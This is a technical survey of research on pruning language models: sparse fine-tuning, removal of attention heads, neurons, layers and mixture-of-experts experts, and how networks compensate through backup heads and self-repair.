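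Their explanation is that each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's behaviour only slightly and in few independent ways. On the sorting task, they estimate that about 44 directions in weight space account for nearly all of the gradient's variation. If each direction is spread over many weights, a large enough random sample can produce almost any useful change. The theory may explain why random masks work, but it does not predict how many weights they need, since the 0.5B model already did much worse with 49,000 trainable weights, more than a thousand times the number of directions.

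The tests covered only small models and fairly narrow tasks. Sparse training also collapsed more often than full training and needed learning rates at least 100 times higher.

### Learning with 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trainable values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, does not select existing weights. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction:

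W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the two strongest patterns in W, and the P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Different matrices can share these numbers, so a few can adjust every layer. Each correction spreads over a whole matrix, so training 13 numbers can change billions of weights slightly. This is almost the reverse of Adewuyi and colleagues' design, which changes a few weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

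Training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Training the same parameters to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83% and 84%, respectively. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model learn many irrelevant details of each solution, while a reward indicates only whether an answer was right.

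The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store a method for solving arithmetic problems. The model must already have had the skill, and training made it use that skill more reliably. Morris and colleagues propose that only the style of the answers had to change, for example by becoming longer. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers to reach the same performance, and fewer than five hardly helped them.

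The size of the improvement also depends on the set-up. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different baseline, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2%. These results show how small a change can bring out an ability, but they don't measure how many weights the ability uses.

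### What a ticket preserves in a toy network

It is hard to tell what a successful mask has preserved in a language model. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore studied small networks that learn logical formulas in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026). Each formula is true if at least one of its clauses is true, and a clause is true if all four of its inputs are on.

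A matrix C₀ mixes the inputs before they reach the hidden neurons, so the first-layer weights W₁ look meaningless. The product C₁ = W₁C₀ shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. In a trained network, C₁ has clear patterns. For example, a neuron that detects a clause has positive values for all four of its inputs.

Bebchuk and Shavit trained a network with 32 hidden neurons, kept half of its 512 first-layer weights using a score like Optimal Brain Surgeon's, and reset them to their initial values. After retraining, this ticket reached an accuracy of 0.767, compared with 0.771 for the dense network and 0.736 for a random mask.

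The ticket's advantage was already present before retraining, because more of its early patterns were in the positions where the network would later use them. With either mask, about 37% of all possible positions in C₁ started close to a useful pattern. But among the positions that ended up holding one, 69% had started close in the ticket, compared with 55% under the random mask.

After retraining, the ticket reproduced only 53% of the dense network's patterns on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask. Other patterns reappeared on different neurons. Training often dropped a promising pattern from a neuron that already held several others, where the patterns would interfere with one another. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a set of compatible positions from which the patterns can develop, and that different sets of weights can provide such a set. They limit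 this claim to small networks that compute logical formulas, so it only suggests what may happen in transformers.

In one of Bebchuk and Shavit's example runs, the trained dense network had an accuracy of 0.978. When they kept only the largest quarter of its first-layer weights at their trained values, accuracy fell to 0.725. When they reset the same quarter to its starting values and retrained it, accuracy reached 0.963. Those weights could therefore learn the formula almost perfectly without the others, even though the dense network had relied on the others as well.

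## Removing attention heads and measuring how the others compensate

An attention head is large enough that researchers can test every head in a model separately, which is impossible with single weights. Two studies from 2019 concluded that most heads in a trained transformer are dispensable. Later experiments complicated this conclusion by showing that when one head is removed, other parts of the network often change what they do. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the head did little.

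### The two studies of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested an English-to-French translation model and a version of BERT trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which generates the French one. It has 96 heads that connect words within the English sentence, 96 that connect words within the translation, and 96 that connect words in the translation to words in the English sentence.

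"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" removed each of a translation model's 96 encoder heads, one at a time, by multiplying the head's output by a mask variable ξ_h set to 0. After each removal, it measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points.

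Most layers still worked with only one head, but some did not. The worst case was the last layer of attention from the translation to the English sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the translation score by more than 13 points.

To remove heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues needed a quick estimate of each head's importance. They used the gradient of the loss L with respect to the mask variable:

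I_h = average over examples of |∂L ÷ ∂ξ_h| = average over examples of |Att_h(x)ᵀ · ∂L ÷ ∂Att_h(x)|

Here Att_h(x) is the head's output on example x. The second form needs only the output and its gradient, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to score every head on an example. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, this score uses first-order effects. It takes the absolute value before averaging so that examples on which a head helps don't cancel those on which it hurts.

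Michel and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring heads and leaving the other weights unchanged. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance dropped sharply. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60%.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used training to decide which heads to remove. Their main model translated English into Russian and had 48 encoder heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate g_i and wanted to penalise the number of open gates, but a count has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random, with a trainable probability of being exactly zero, and minimised

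translation loss + λ × Σ (1 − P(g_i = 0))

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger λ closes more of them. By the end of training, almost every gate was reliably open or reliably closed. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on a standard translation dataset, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles.

Voita and colleagues had already looked for heads with recognisable roles. Some nearly always attended to the next or previous word. Others linked verbs to their subjects or objects more accurately than a guess based on distance, and one head in the first layer picked out the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed these heads last. When 17 of the 48 heads were left, every role was still present.

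### One head at a time or many together

In Michel and colleagues' experiments, the effects of removing single heads poorly predicted the effect of removing many. The changes in BLEU from removing each of the 96 encoder heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.6 points, so if the effects were additive, deleting every encoder head would improve the translations. Deleting 80% of them instead lowered BLEU from 36 to about 30. The sum is a rough figure, because most of the separate changes are too small to distinguish from noise. Many heads evidently can substitute for one another, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

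This redundancy develops during training. In a smaller German–English model, Michel and colleagues repeated the removal experiment after each pass through the training data. In the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, regardless of which heads they were. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85 to 90% of its BLEU score.

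Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share of heads than Michel and colleagues did, partly because the figure of 38 out of 48 covers only the encoder. When they put gates on every kind of head, the model lost encoder heads first. In both studies, the heads that attend from the translation to the source were the hardest to remove. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed. They froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of the removed heads, but the remaining encoder heads still could. As the number of heads shrank, some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The last ten heads therefore did more than they had in the dense model, and the other 38 may have contributed to that model before they were removed.

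Further training can recover much of the performance lost to pruning, as it did for the "bad" subnetworks of BERT. Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the translation model and compared the pruned model with a network that had the same arrangement of heads but was trained from random weights. With 26 heads left, the pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the one trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the dense model. A network with 26 heads can thus learn most of the task from random weights, though starting from the trained weights added about half a point.

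One can find out how much depends on further training by learning the gates while freezing every weight. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* does this with older language models. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL improved perplexity on WikiText from 10.08 to 9.16, while removing the same number at random raised it to 146.82. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 374 of 1,024 heads lowered perplexity from 6.90 to 6.73, while random removal raised it to 17.20. So a well-chosen mask can remove a third to three fifths of the heads without adjusting the other weights.

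Perplexity probably improved because the gates were trained on other passages from WikiText, so the choice of heads adapted the model to that kind of text. But the pruned model could continue word for word only 473 of the 5,540 training passages that the intact GPT-2-XL could. When the gates were trained instead on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed only 558 heads. These were a different set, so a head that is redundant on one kind of text may be needed on another.

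### Backup heads

A head that seems redundant may be important even on a single task. The clearest example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once.

Wang and colleagues found three heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. They measured performance using logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. In the intact model, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, replacing the heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people, this difference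 fell by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues called the eight that now contributed most to the right answer backup name movers. Four of these heads already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The rest did something else, such as copying both names equally. The three heads mainly responsible for producing the answer would have looked almost useless if judged by ablation alone.

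Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that can work without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-weight model that Google DeepMind had trained without it.

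### How much of the effect returns

Measuring compensation requires two numbers. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right token, ignoring anything later components do with that output. Ablation measures the total change in the logit, including changes in later components. The difference between them is called self-repair:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

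Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person played. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which tended to lower the logit of the predicted token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The method reveals little about early layers, which have almost no direct effect on the output and matter mainly through how later layers use their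 results.

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied too much to summarize with a single percentage. For the same head, the repair could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

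Some heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that models don't seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, or of heads that attend to the previous token. They suggest that a model may need these basic operations so constantly that the same heads always perform them.

### Compensation without a replacement

The formula for self-repair also counts changes in which no other component takes over the removed head's function. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines two heads in GPT-2 small that lower a word's logit when earlier components are about to copy it from the text. This usually helps, because models tend to predict repeated words too strongly. In the task with two names, these heads lower the logit of the correct name, which the name movers raise. Removing the name movers leaves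 less to suppress, so the two heads lower that logit by less and it recovers. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the task. The backup heads contribute through a different mechanism.

The distinction affects how to interpret an ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, but the head's net contribution was only 0.3. The ablation therefore measures the head's importance correctly, and the direct effect overstates it. When a backup head takes over, the direct effect is accurate and the ablation understates the original head's importance, because that head supplied the answer in the intact model.

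Corrections of this kind are common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output partly opposed that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (Unrelated outputs score about 0, and exact opposites score −1.) When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Removing part of a layer in these models should therefore remove some of the correction that follows. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

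Normalization can also create the appearance of repair. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the removal magnifies the rest by 2%. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the information that the head supplied.

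Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The type of ablation also matters. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, replacing its output with zero always shrank the residual stream, while replacing it with the head's output on other text shrank the stream on 91% of the tokens. Pruning a head sets its output to zero, so the rescaling fully affects pruning experiments.

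Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with so little loss in performance. It could also help explain why performance drops suddenly after 20 or 40% of heads are removed, because removing many heads eventually removes the backups too. Neither idea has been tested directly on the 2019 models. The cause hardly matters to someone who only wants a smaller model, since a head that others can replace is still safe to remove. But it matters for locating a function, because a list of heads that the model can't lose may leave out the ones that normally perform it.

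### Head removal in current models

The early finding holds in current language models for most single heads and for a modest share of heads removed together. The best evidence on joint removal comes from *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which scored each head by the average share of attention it gives to the first token, often an attention sink. A head that attends almost only to this token adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text. Removing such heads one at a time barely changed accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. Removing heads that attend elsewhere had more varied effects and sometimes clearly lowered accuracy.

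Sok and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads together, without adjusting any other weights. They left the first and last layers intact. The table gives average accuracy over eight multiple-choice tasks and perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.31 → 19.87 |
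| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 → 69.4 | 10.18 → 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 → 63.1 | 7.71 → 20.55 |

Pruning 12.5% hardly changes accuracy. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B loses about four points of average accuracy, but its MMLU score falls from 65.3% to 52.4% and its perplexity more than doubles. Removing a different set of heads can raise perplexity less but lower accuracy more. At 25%, a structured version of Wanda raised the same model's perplexity only to 10.75 but lowered its average accuracy to 57.2%.

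These percentages count attention heads, which hold a small part of the network's weights. In models where the feed-forward blocks hold more than 80% of each layer's weights, a quarter of the heads holds less than 5%. Even if most heads were dispensable, we would still know little about whether the network needs most of its weights.

Multiple-choice questions are also an undemanding test. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) had three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B, all tuned to follow instructions, write full solutions to the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500. They removed one head at a time from four layers of each model. Many removals did no harm, and some raised accuracy. Removing one particular head from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model raised its score on counting and probability problems by 16%.

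They conclude that some heads contribute redundant or even harmful information. The evidence for harmful heads is weak, because the reported gains compare the intact model with the best of many pruned versions, chosen after seeing the results. MATH-500 has only about 70 problems per subject on average, which makes the scores noisy. The highest of a dozen noisy scores will usually beat the intact model's single score, even if no removal has any real effect.

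The detailed results for one layer of the 1.5B model support this doubt. The intact model solved 49% of the geometry problems. Of the 12 versions with one head missing, 11 did better and the other matched it. The intact model solved 89% of the number theory problems, and only one of the 12 versions did better, while eight did worse. The intact model was probably slightly unlucky in geometry and lucky in number theory, since it is unlikely that nearly every head in the layer harms the first and helps with the second. The experiment does support the older, more modest claim that a model can usually spare any one head, even when it has to write out a long solution.

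The exception was head 3 of the first layer, whose removal reduced accuracy almost to zero in three of the four models. By contrast, the most damaging removal among the encoder heads that Michel and colleagues tested lowered the score by about half a point out of 36. Nguyen and colleagues compare their result to super weights in early layers, but they did not investigate why removing this head does so much damage.

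## Removing neurons, layers and experts

Researchers can remove single neurons from a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which contain most of its weights. They can also remove whole layers, including attention. Many newer models have alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and researchers can remove experts too.

### Neurons chosen by the facts they respond to

To remove a feed-forward neuron, an experimenter deletes one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down projection. The rest of the block works as before, because its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

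block output = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_f d_f

Neuron k adds the term a_k d_k to the output, where a_k is the number it passes to the down projection and d_k is its column of that matrix. *TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) scores each neuron by projecting its term onto the whole output and averaging the result over tokens. For each token, the projections of all the neurons add up to the length of the output, so the score measures how much of that length a neuron supplies on average.

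In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead chose neurons by the inputs they respond to. They asked two Llama-2 models questions about 12 types of fact, such as who runs a company or which constellation a star belongs to, and measured how well each neuron's average output separated questions about one type from questions about the others. They then set the outputs of the 3,000 neurons that best separated one type to zero and asked about 50 facts of that type with new subjects. They counted every output of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer as a neuron, which gives 835,584 neurons in the 7B model, so 3,000 is about 0.4%.

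Accuracy fell clearly for most types of fact, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. But accuracy reached zero for only one type, in the 13B model. The number of neurons needed to lower accuracy also varied widely across types. Switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 switched off.

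Many of these facts have some form of backup. The 7B model answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 neurons off but wrongly with 3,000 off. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the additional 2,000, it got 78 of the 103 right. For those 78, the model could answer with either group of neurons off, but not with both off. Facts the model still recalled with all 3,000 neurons off tended to be more common in a large public text collection, although the difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model.

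Different types of fact also share neurons. The set for occupations and the set for sporting positions share 297 neurons, whereas two random sets would share about 11. Switching off the neurons for constellations also worsened answers about which continent a landmark is on, perhaps because both involve location. Liu and colleagues chose the neurons using English questions, but switching them off usually also lowered accuracy in the other five languages they tested.

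Some removals seemed to improve accuracy. The 7B model named people's mothers correctly more often after the neurons for any one of five other types of fact were removed. Liu and colleagues conclude that neurons for one type of fact can interfere with another type. But each type had only 50 test questions, so one extra correct answer adds two percentage points, and small gains may be due to chance.

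### Layers that look idle

Without layer 20, layer 21 receives the residual stream as layer 19 left it, which may be close to what it would have received anyway. *ShortGPT* (2024) uses this closeness to choose which layers to delete. Its score, Block Influence, is defined as

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer

*ShortGPT* scores each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream, and removes the layers with scores nearest zero first. It reports that models kept about 90% of their performance with about 25% of their parameters removed.

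Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers from the end, always keeping the final one, and then briefly trained the rest (*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, 2024; method as described by Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, 2024). Accuracy on question answering hardly changed.

Later measurements also suggested that deep layers do little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reported that layers in the second half of a model do not build on the intermediate results of earlier layers, even when the input is complex. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth across Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, though its measures were somewhat unstable.

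A small change to the stream can still matter if later layers or the output depend on it. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines Block Influence with an estimate of how a change at each layer carries through to the end of the network. At the same sparsity, models pruned with the combined score were up to 19 points more accurate than those pruned with Block Influence alone.

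Retained accuracy can also overstate how much of a model's ability survives pruning. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *PIP* that their pruned model kept over 85% of the original accuracy after losing about 20% of its parameters, on seven tasks with two or four answer options. Guessing would score about 36% on average on these tasks, so a model that fell from 65% to 55%, keeping about 85% of its accuracy, would keep only about two thirds of its margin over guessing.

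### Layers in generation and reasoning

Models with missing layers keep more of their performance on multiple-choice tests than on generative tasks, where they have to write the answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained what was left of each on answers written by the intact model. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tasks but only 63.4% of its original performance on generative tasks.

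They also tried a more favourable set-up, training all the remaining weights on the practice problems of GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% when intact, and Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Longer training might close the gap. They examined only one model with much more training, a Llama with half its layers removed and about 94 billion tokens of retraining. It kept only about half of its baseline score on GSM8K, but it differed from the others in too many ways for a clean comparison.

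Removing a layer can hurt more than the model's ability to write long answers. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first token of each answer. The model did much worse without certain layers near the middle. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses. News summaries mostly stayed as good as before. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports sharp drops on GSM8K after removing middle or deep layers. So a layer that does not build on earlier results may still supply something the answer needs.

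*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tests pruned models on questions that the intact models could answer both in their own words and by picking from a list. The pruned models often still picked the right answer but no longer gave it in their own words, although a few of those picks may be lucky guesses.

Many more layers can be removed when the task doesn't require generating text. Thennal D K and colleagues turned language models into text encoders, which represent a passage as a single vector for uses such as search. They cut layers from the end of each model, then trained it for 1,000 steps. Removing up to 30% of the layers had almost no effect, and removing 80% lowered their best model's score only from 64.9 to 59.8. They suggest that early layers mainly build a representation of the text and the last ones turn it into a prediction of the next token.

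### The best possible choice of layers

A model has only a few dozen layers, so researchers can search for the best set to remove, whereas testing every mask over single weights is impossible. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, grouped the layers of four models into adjacent pairs and tested every possible set of up to four or six pairs, about 53,000 pruned models in all. The table shows WikiText perplexity for the best way to remove eight layers. The intact models' perplexities are high partly because the test passages were only 256 tokens long.

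| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Best choice | Best choice with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 of 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

Perplexity rises quickly as more layers are removed. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 53.0 with the best choice of ten layers removed and 84.2 with the best choice of twelve. No other choice would have done less damage, at least among sets made up of adjacent pairs of layers.

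The repair in the last column replaces each run of missing layers with a linear map, fitted to reproduce the run's effect on the residual stream. The map merges into the down projection just before the gap, so it adds no weights. In all four models it removes roughly half of the increase in loss. The missing layers were therefore contributing to the model's function, but one adjusted matrix can approximate much of what they did.

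Su and colleagues also measured how layers depend on one another. In each model, there were three to five pairs, usually including the first ones, where removing just one pair more than doubled perplexity. Among the others, removing two nearby pairs together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This extra damage shrank as the distance between the pairs grew, and almost vanished beyond about ten layers. It remained when they replaced each missing layer with its average contribution, so they attribute it to lost computation. Nearby layers may partly compensate for each other, as attention heads do.

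This makes removing a continuous block of layers a poor choice. When at least eight layers were removed, removing the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than removing the best scattered set. Gromov and colleagues' rule removes one block, which may partly explain why their models needed further training. With the linear repair, however, a single block is close to the best choice, because one linear map can approximate all the layers in it.

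### How many experts can go

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many experts and a small router that picks a few of them for each token x. The layer adds up their outputs:

layer output = sum over the chosen experts of g_i(x) · f_i(x)

Here f_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, has 384 experts per layer and uses eight per token. Experts can hold nearly all of a model's weights, as in Qwen3.5-122B, where they hold 116 billion of 122 billion (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*).

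When an expert is removed, the router sends each affected token to the next-best expert, whereas a removed layer has no substitute. The damage from removing an expert therefore depends partly on how well the substitute handles those tokens.

The simplest rule removes the experts that the router picks least often. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each expert by the average size of its weighted output, g_i(x) · ‖f_i(x)‖, over only the tokens that use it. Suppose one expert handles 10% of tokens with an average score of 1, and another handles 1% with an average of 5. The simplest rule would remove the second expert, but REAP would keep it because it contributes more to each token it handles.

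The table gives Lasby and colleagues' results, in per cent, for REAP with half the experts removed and no retraining.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8 → 54.1 | 88.7 → 85.7 | 72.1 → 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 → 51.5 | 88.2 → 85.7 | 74.7 → 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 → 61.9 | – | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 → 62.4 | – | 78.0 → 64.3 |

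The two largest models also kept their ability to fix real software bugs. On SWE-Bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder went from 54.0% to 52.2% and Kimi-K2 from 55.4% to 57.6%. But Kimi-K2's score on using software tools over several turns fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. The choice of which experts to remove made a large difference. When Lasby and colleagues instead removed the least-used half of Qwen3-Coder's experts, its programming score fell to 1%.

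Removing experts lowers multiple-choice scores the most, the opposite of what happens with layers. This is partly because the calibration text used for these scores was mostly about programming. But calibrating on web pages raised them only slightly, so broad knowledge may need more of the experts.

For Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.5-Air, the programming and mathematics scores in the table come from separately pruned versions, each calibrated on its own subject, so they don't show that the same half of the experts is enough for both. Calibrating Qwen3-30B on a combined sample gave lower scores. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4 web pages alone, programming scores collapsed, in some models to zero.

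#### Generalists and specialists

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, attribute this collapse to the common practice of keeping the experts that best reproduce a layer's output on general text. This favours generalists, which help moderately with common text, over specialists that matter a great deal for a few subjects. Their method keeps some generalists, then groups the other experts by the kinds of text they handle well and keeps one from each group.

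Mosaic Pruning compares ways of choosing which four of Mixtral's eight experts to keep in each layer. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks fell from 75.5% to 69.0% with the paper's own method, to 62.4% when experts were chosen by how well they reproduced general text, and to 55.4% when they were chosen at random. The paper reports an average gain of 8.9% on specialised tasks such as mathematics and programming. Its method also uses a more varied calibration sample, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from grouping the experts.

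Scoring experts individually also misses their combined effects. If a token uses two experts whose weighted outputs each have size 1, removing either one gives a squared error of 1, but removing both gives an error of (1 + 1)² = 4 if their outputs point the same way. Tseng and colleagues measure how strongly each pair contributes to the same tokens and include these joint effects when choosing which experts to remove. At high pruning rates, their method beat REAP in every test on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, by a modest 2.8 points on average.

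Instead of deleting experts, one can merge several into one by averaging their weights. On Qwen3-30B with the number of experts halved, Lasby and colleagues found that one merging method beat REAP, which deletes experts, by 54.2% to 50.3% on multiple choice. On creative writing, the merging method scored 0.8% and REAP scored 71.8%. In *DPMA*, Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to select whether to delete each expert, merge it or redirect its tokens to a chosen substitute. With 75% of the experts removed, this beat the best earlier method by up to 6.7 points. They tested only multiple choice, where merging looks best, so their results don't show whether these models can still write.

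### Whole units and scattered weights at equal size

Removing whole units usually does far more damage than deleting the same number of scattered weights. The difference is clearest in OPT-125M when the smallest units or weights are removed first. *StructPrune* (2025) reports a WikiText perplexity of 49 after removing 10% of the model as whole units and 2,084 after removing 30%. *AlphaPruning* (2024) reports 55 after deleting 40% of the weights individually and 193 after deleting 50%.

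Even a mild restriction on which weights can be removed makes pruning more damaging. *A Convex-optimization-based Layer-wise Post-training Pruner for Large Language Models* (2024) applies one method to OPT-6.7B with and without the 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights. The table below includes those results, measured on C4, along with WikiText results for Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for whole blocks come from *MultiPruner* (2025), and the one for scattered weights is Kong and colleagues' result with Wanda. Those two sources use different test settings, so the rises in loss are only roughly comparable.

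| Model | What goes | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 50%, scattered weights | 12.71 → 13.61 | 0.07 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50%, 2:4 pattern | 12.71 → 15.35 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50%, scattered weights | 5.84 → 8.76 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20%, whole blocks and parts of blocks | 6.24 → 13.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20%, whole blocks only | 6.24 → 15.37 | 0.90 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a fifth of the model in whole blocks does about twice as much damage as deleting half of its weights individually. By contrast, *SLEB* (2024) describes language models as robust to the loss of whole layers and reports better perplexity than methods that delete finer units, but it removed only 10 to 20% of the layers, while the other methods removed 20 to 50% of the weights.

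Part of the gap arises because any set of whole units is also a set of single weights, so the best choice of individual weights can never be worse than the best choice of whole units of the same total size. Suppose removing one neuron's two weights would raise the error by 5 and 1, removing another's would raise it by 4 and 1, and these increases add up. Removing the less important weight from each neuron raises the error by 2, while removing the second neuron raises it by 5. Interactions can widen the gap further. *Thanos* (2025) notes that the effect of removing several columns of a matrix together is not well approximated by the sum of their separate effects, and Su and colleagues measured the same thing for nearby layers.

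Removing whole neurons and layers harms a model much more than deleting the same number of scattered weights, which suggests that most of these units contain both important and unimportant weights. If some units held nearly all of the model's function and the rest held almost none, removing the rest would do little more harm than deleting scattered weights. The gap does not show how many weights are important, because it would be similar whether every neuron had a few important weights or many.

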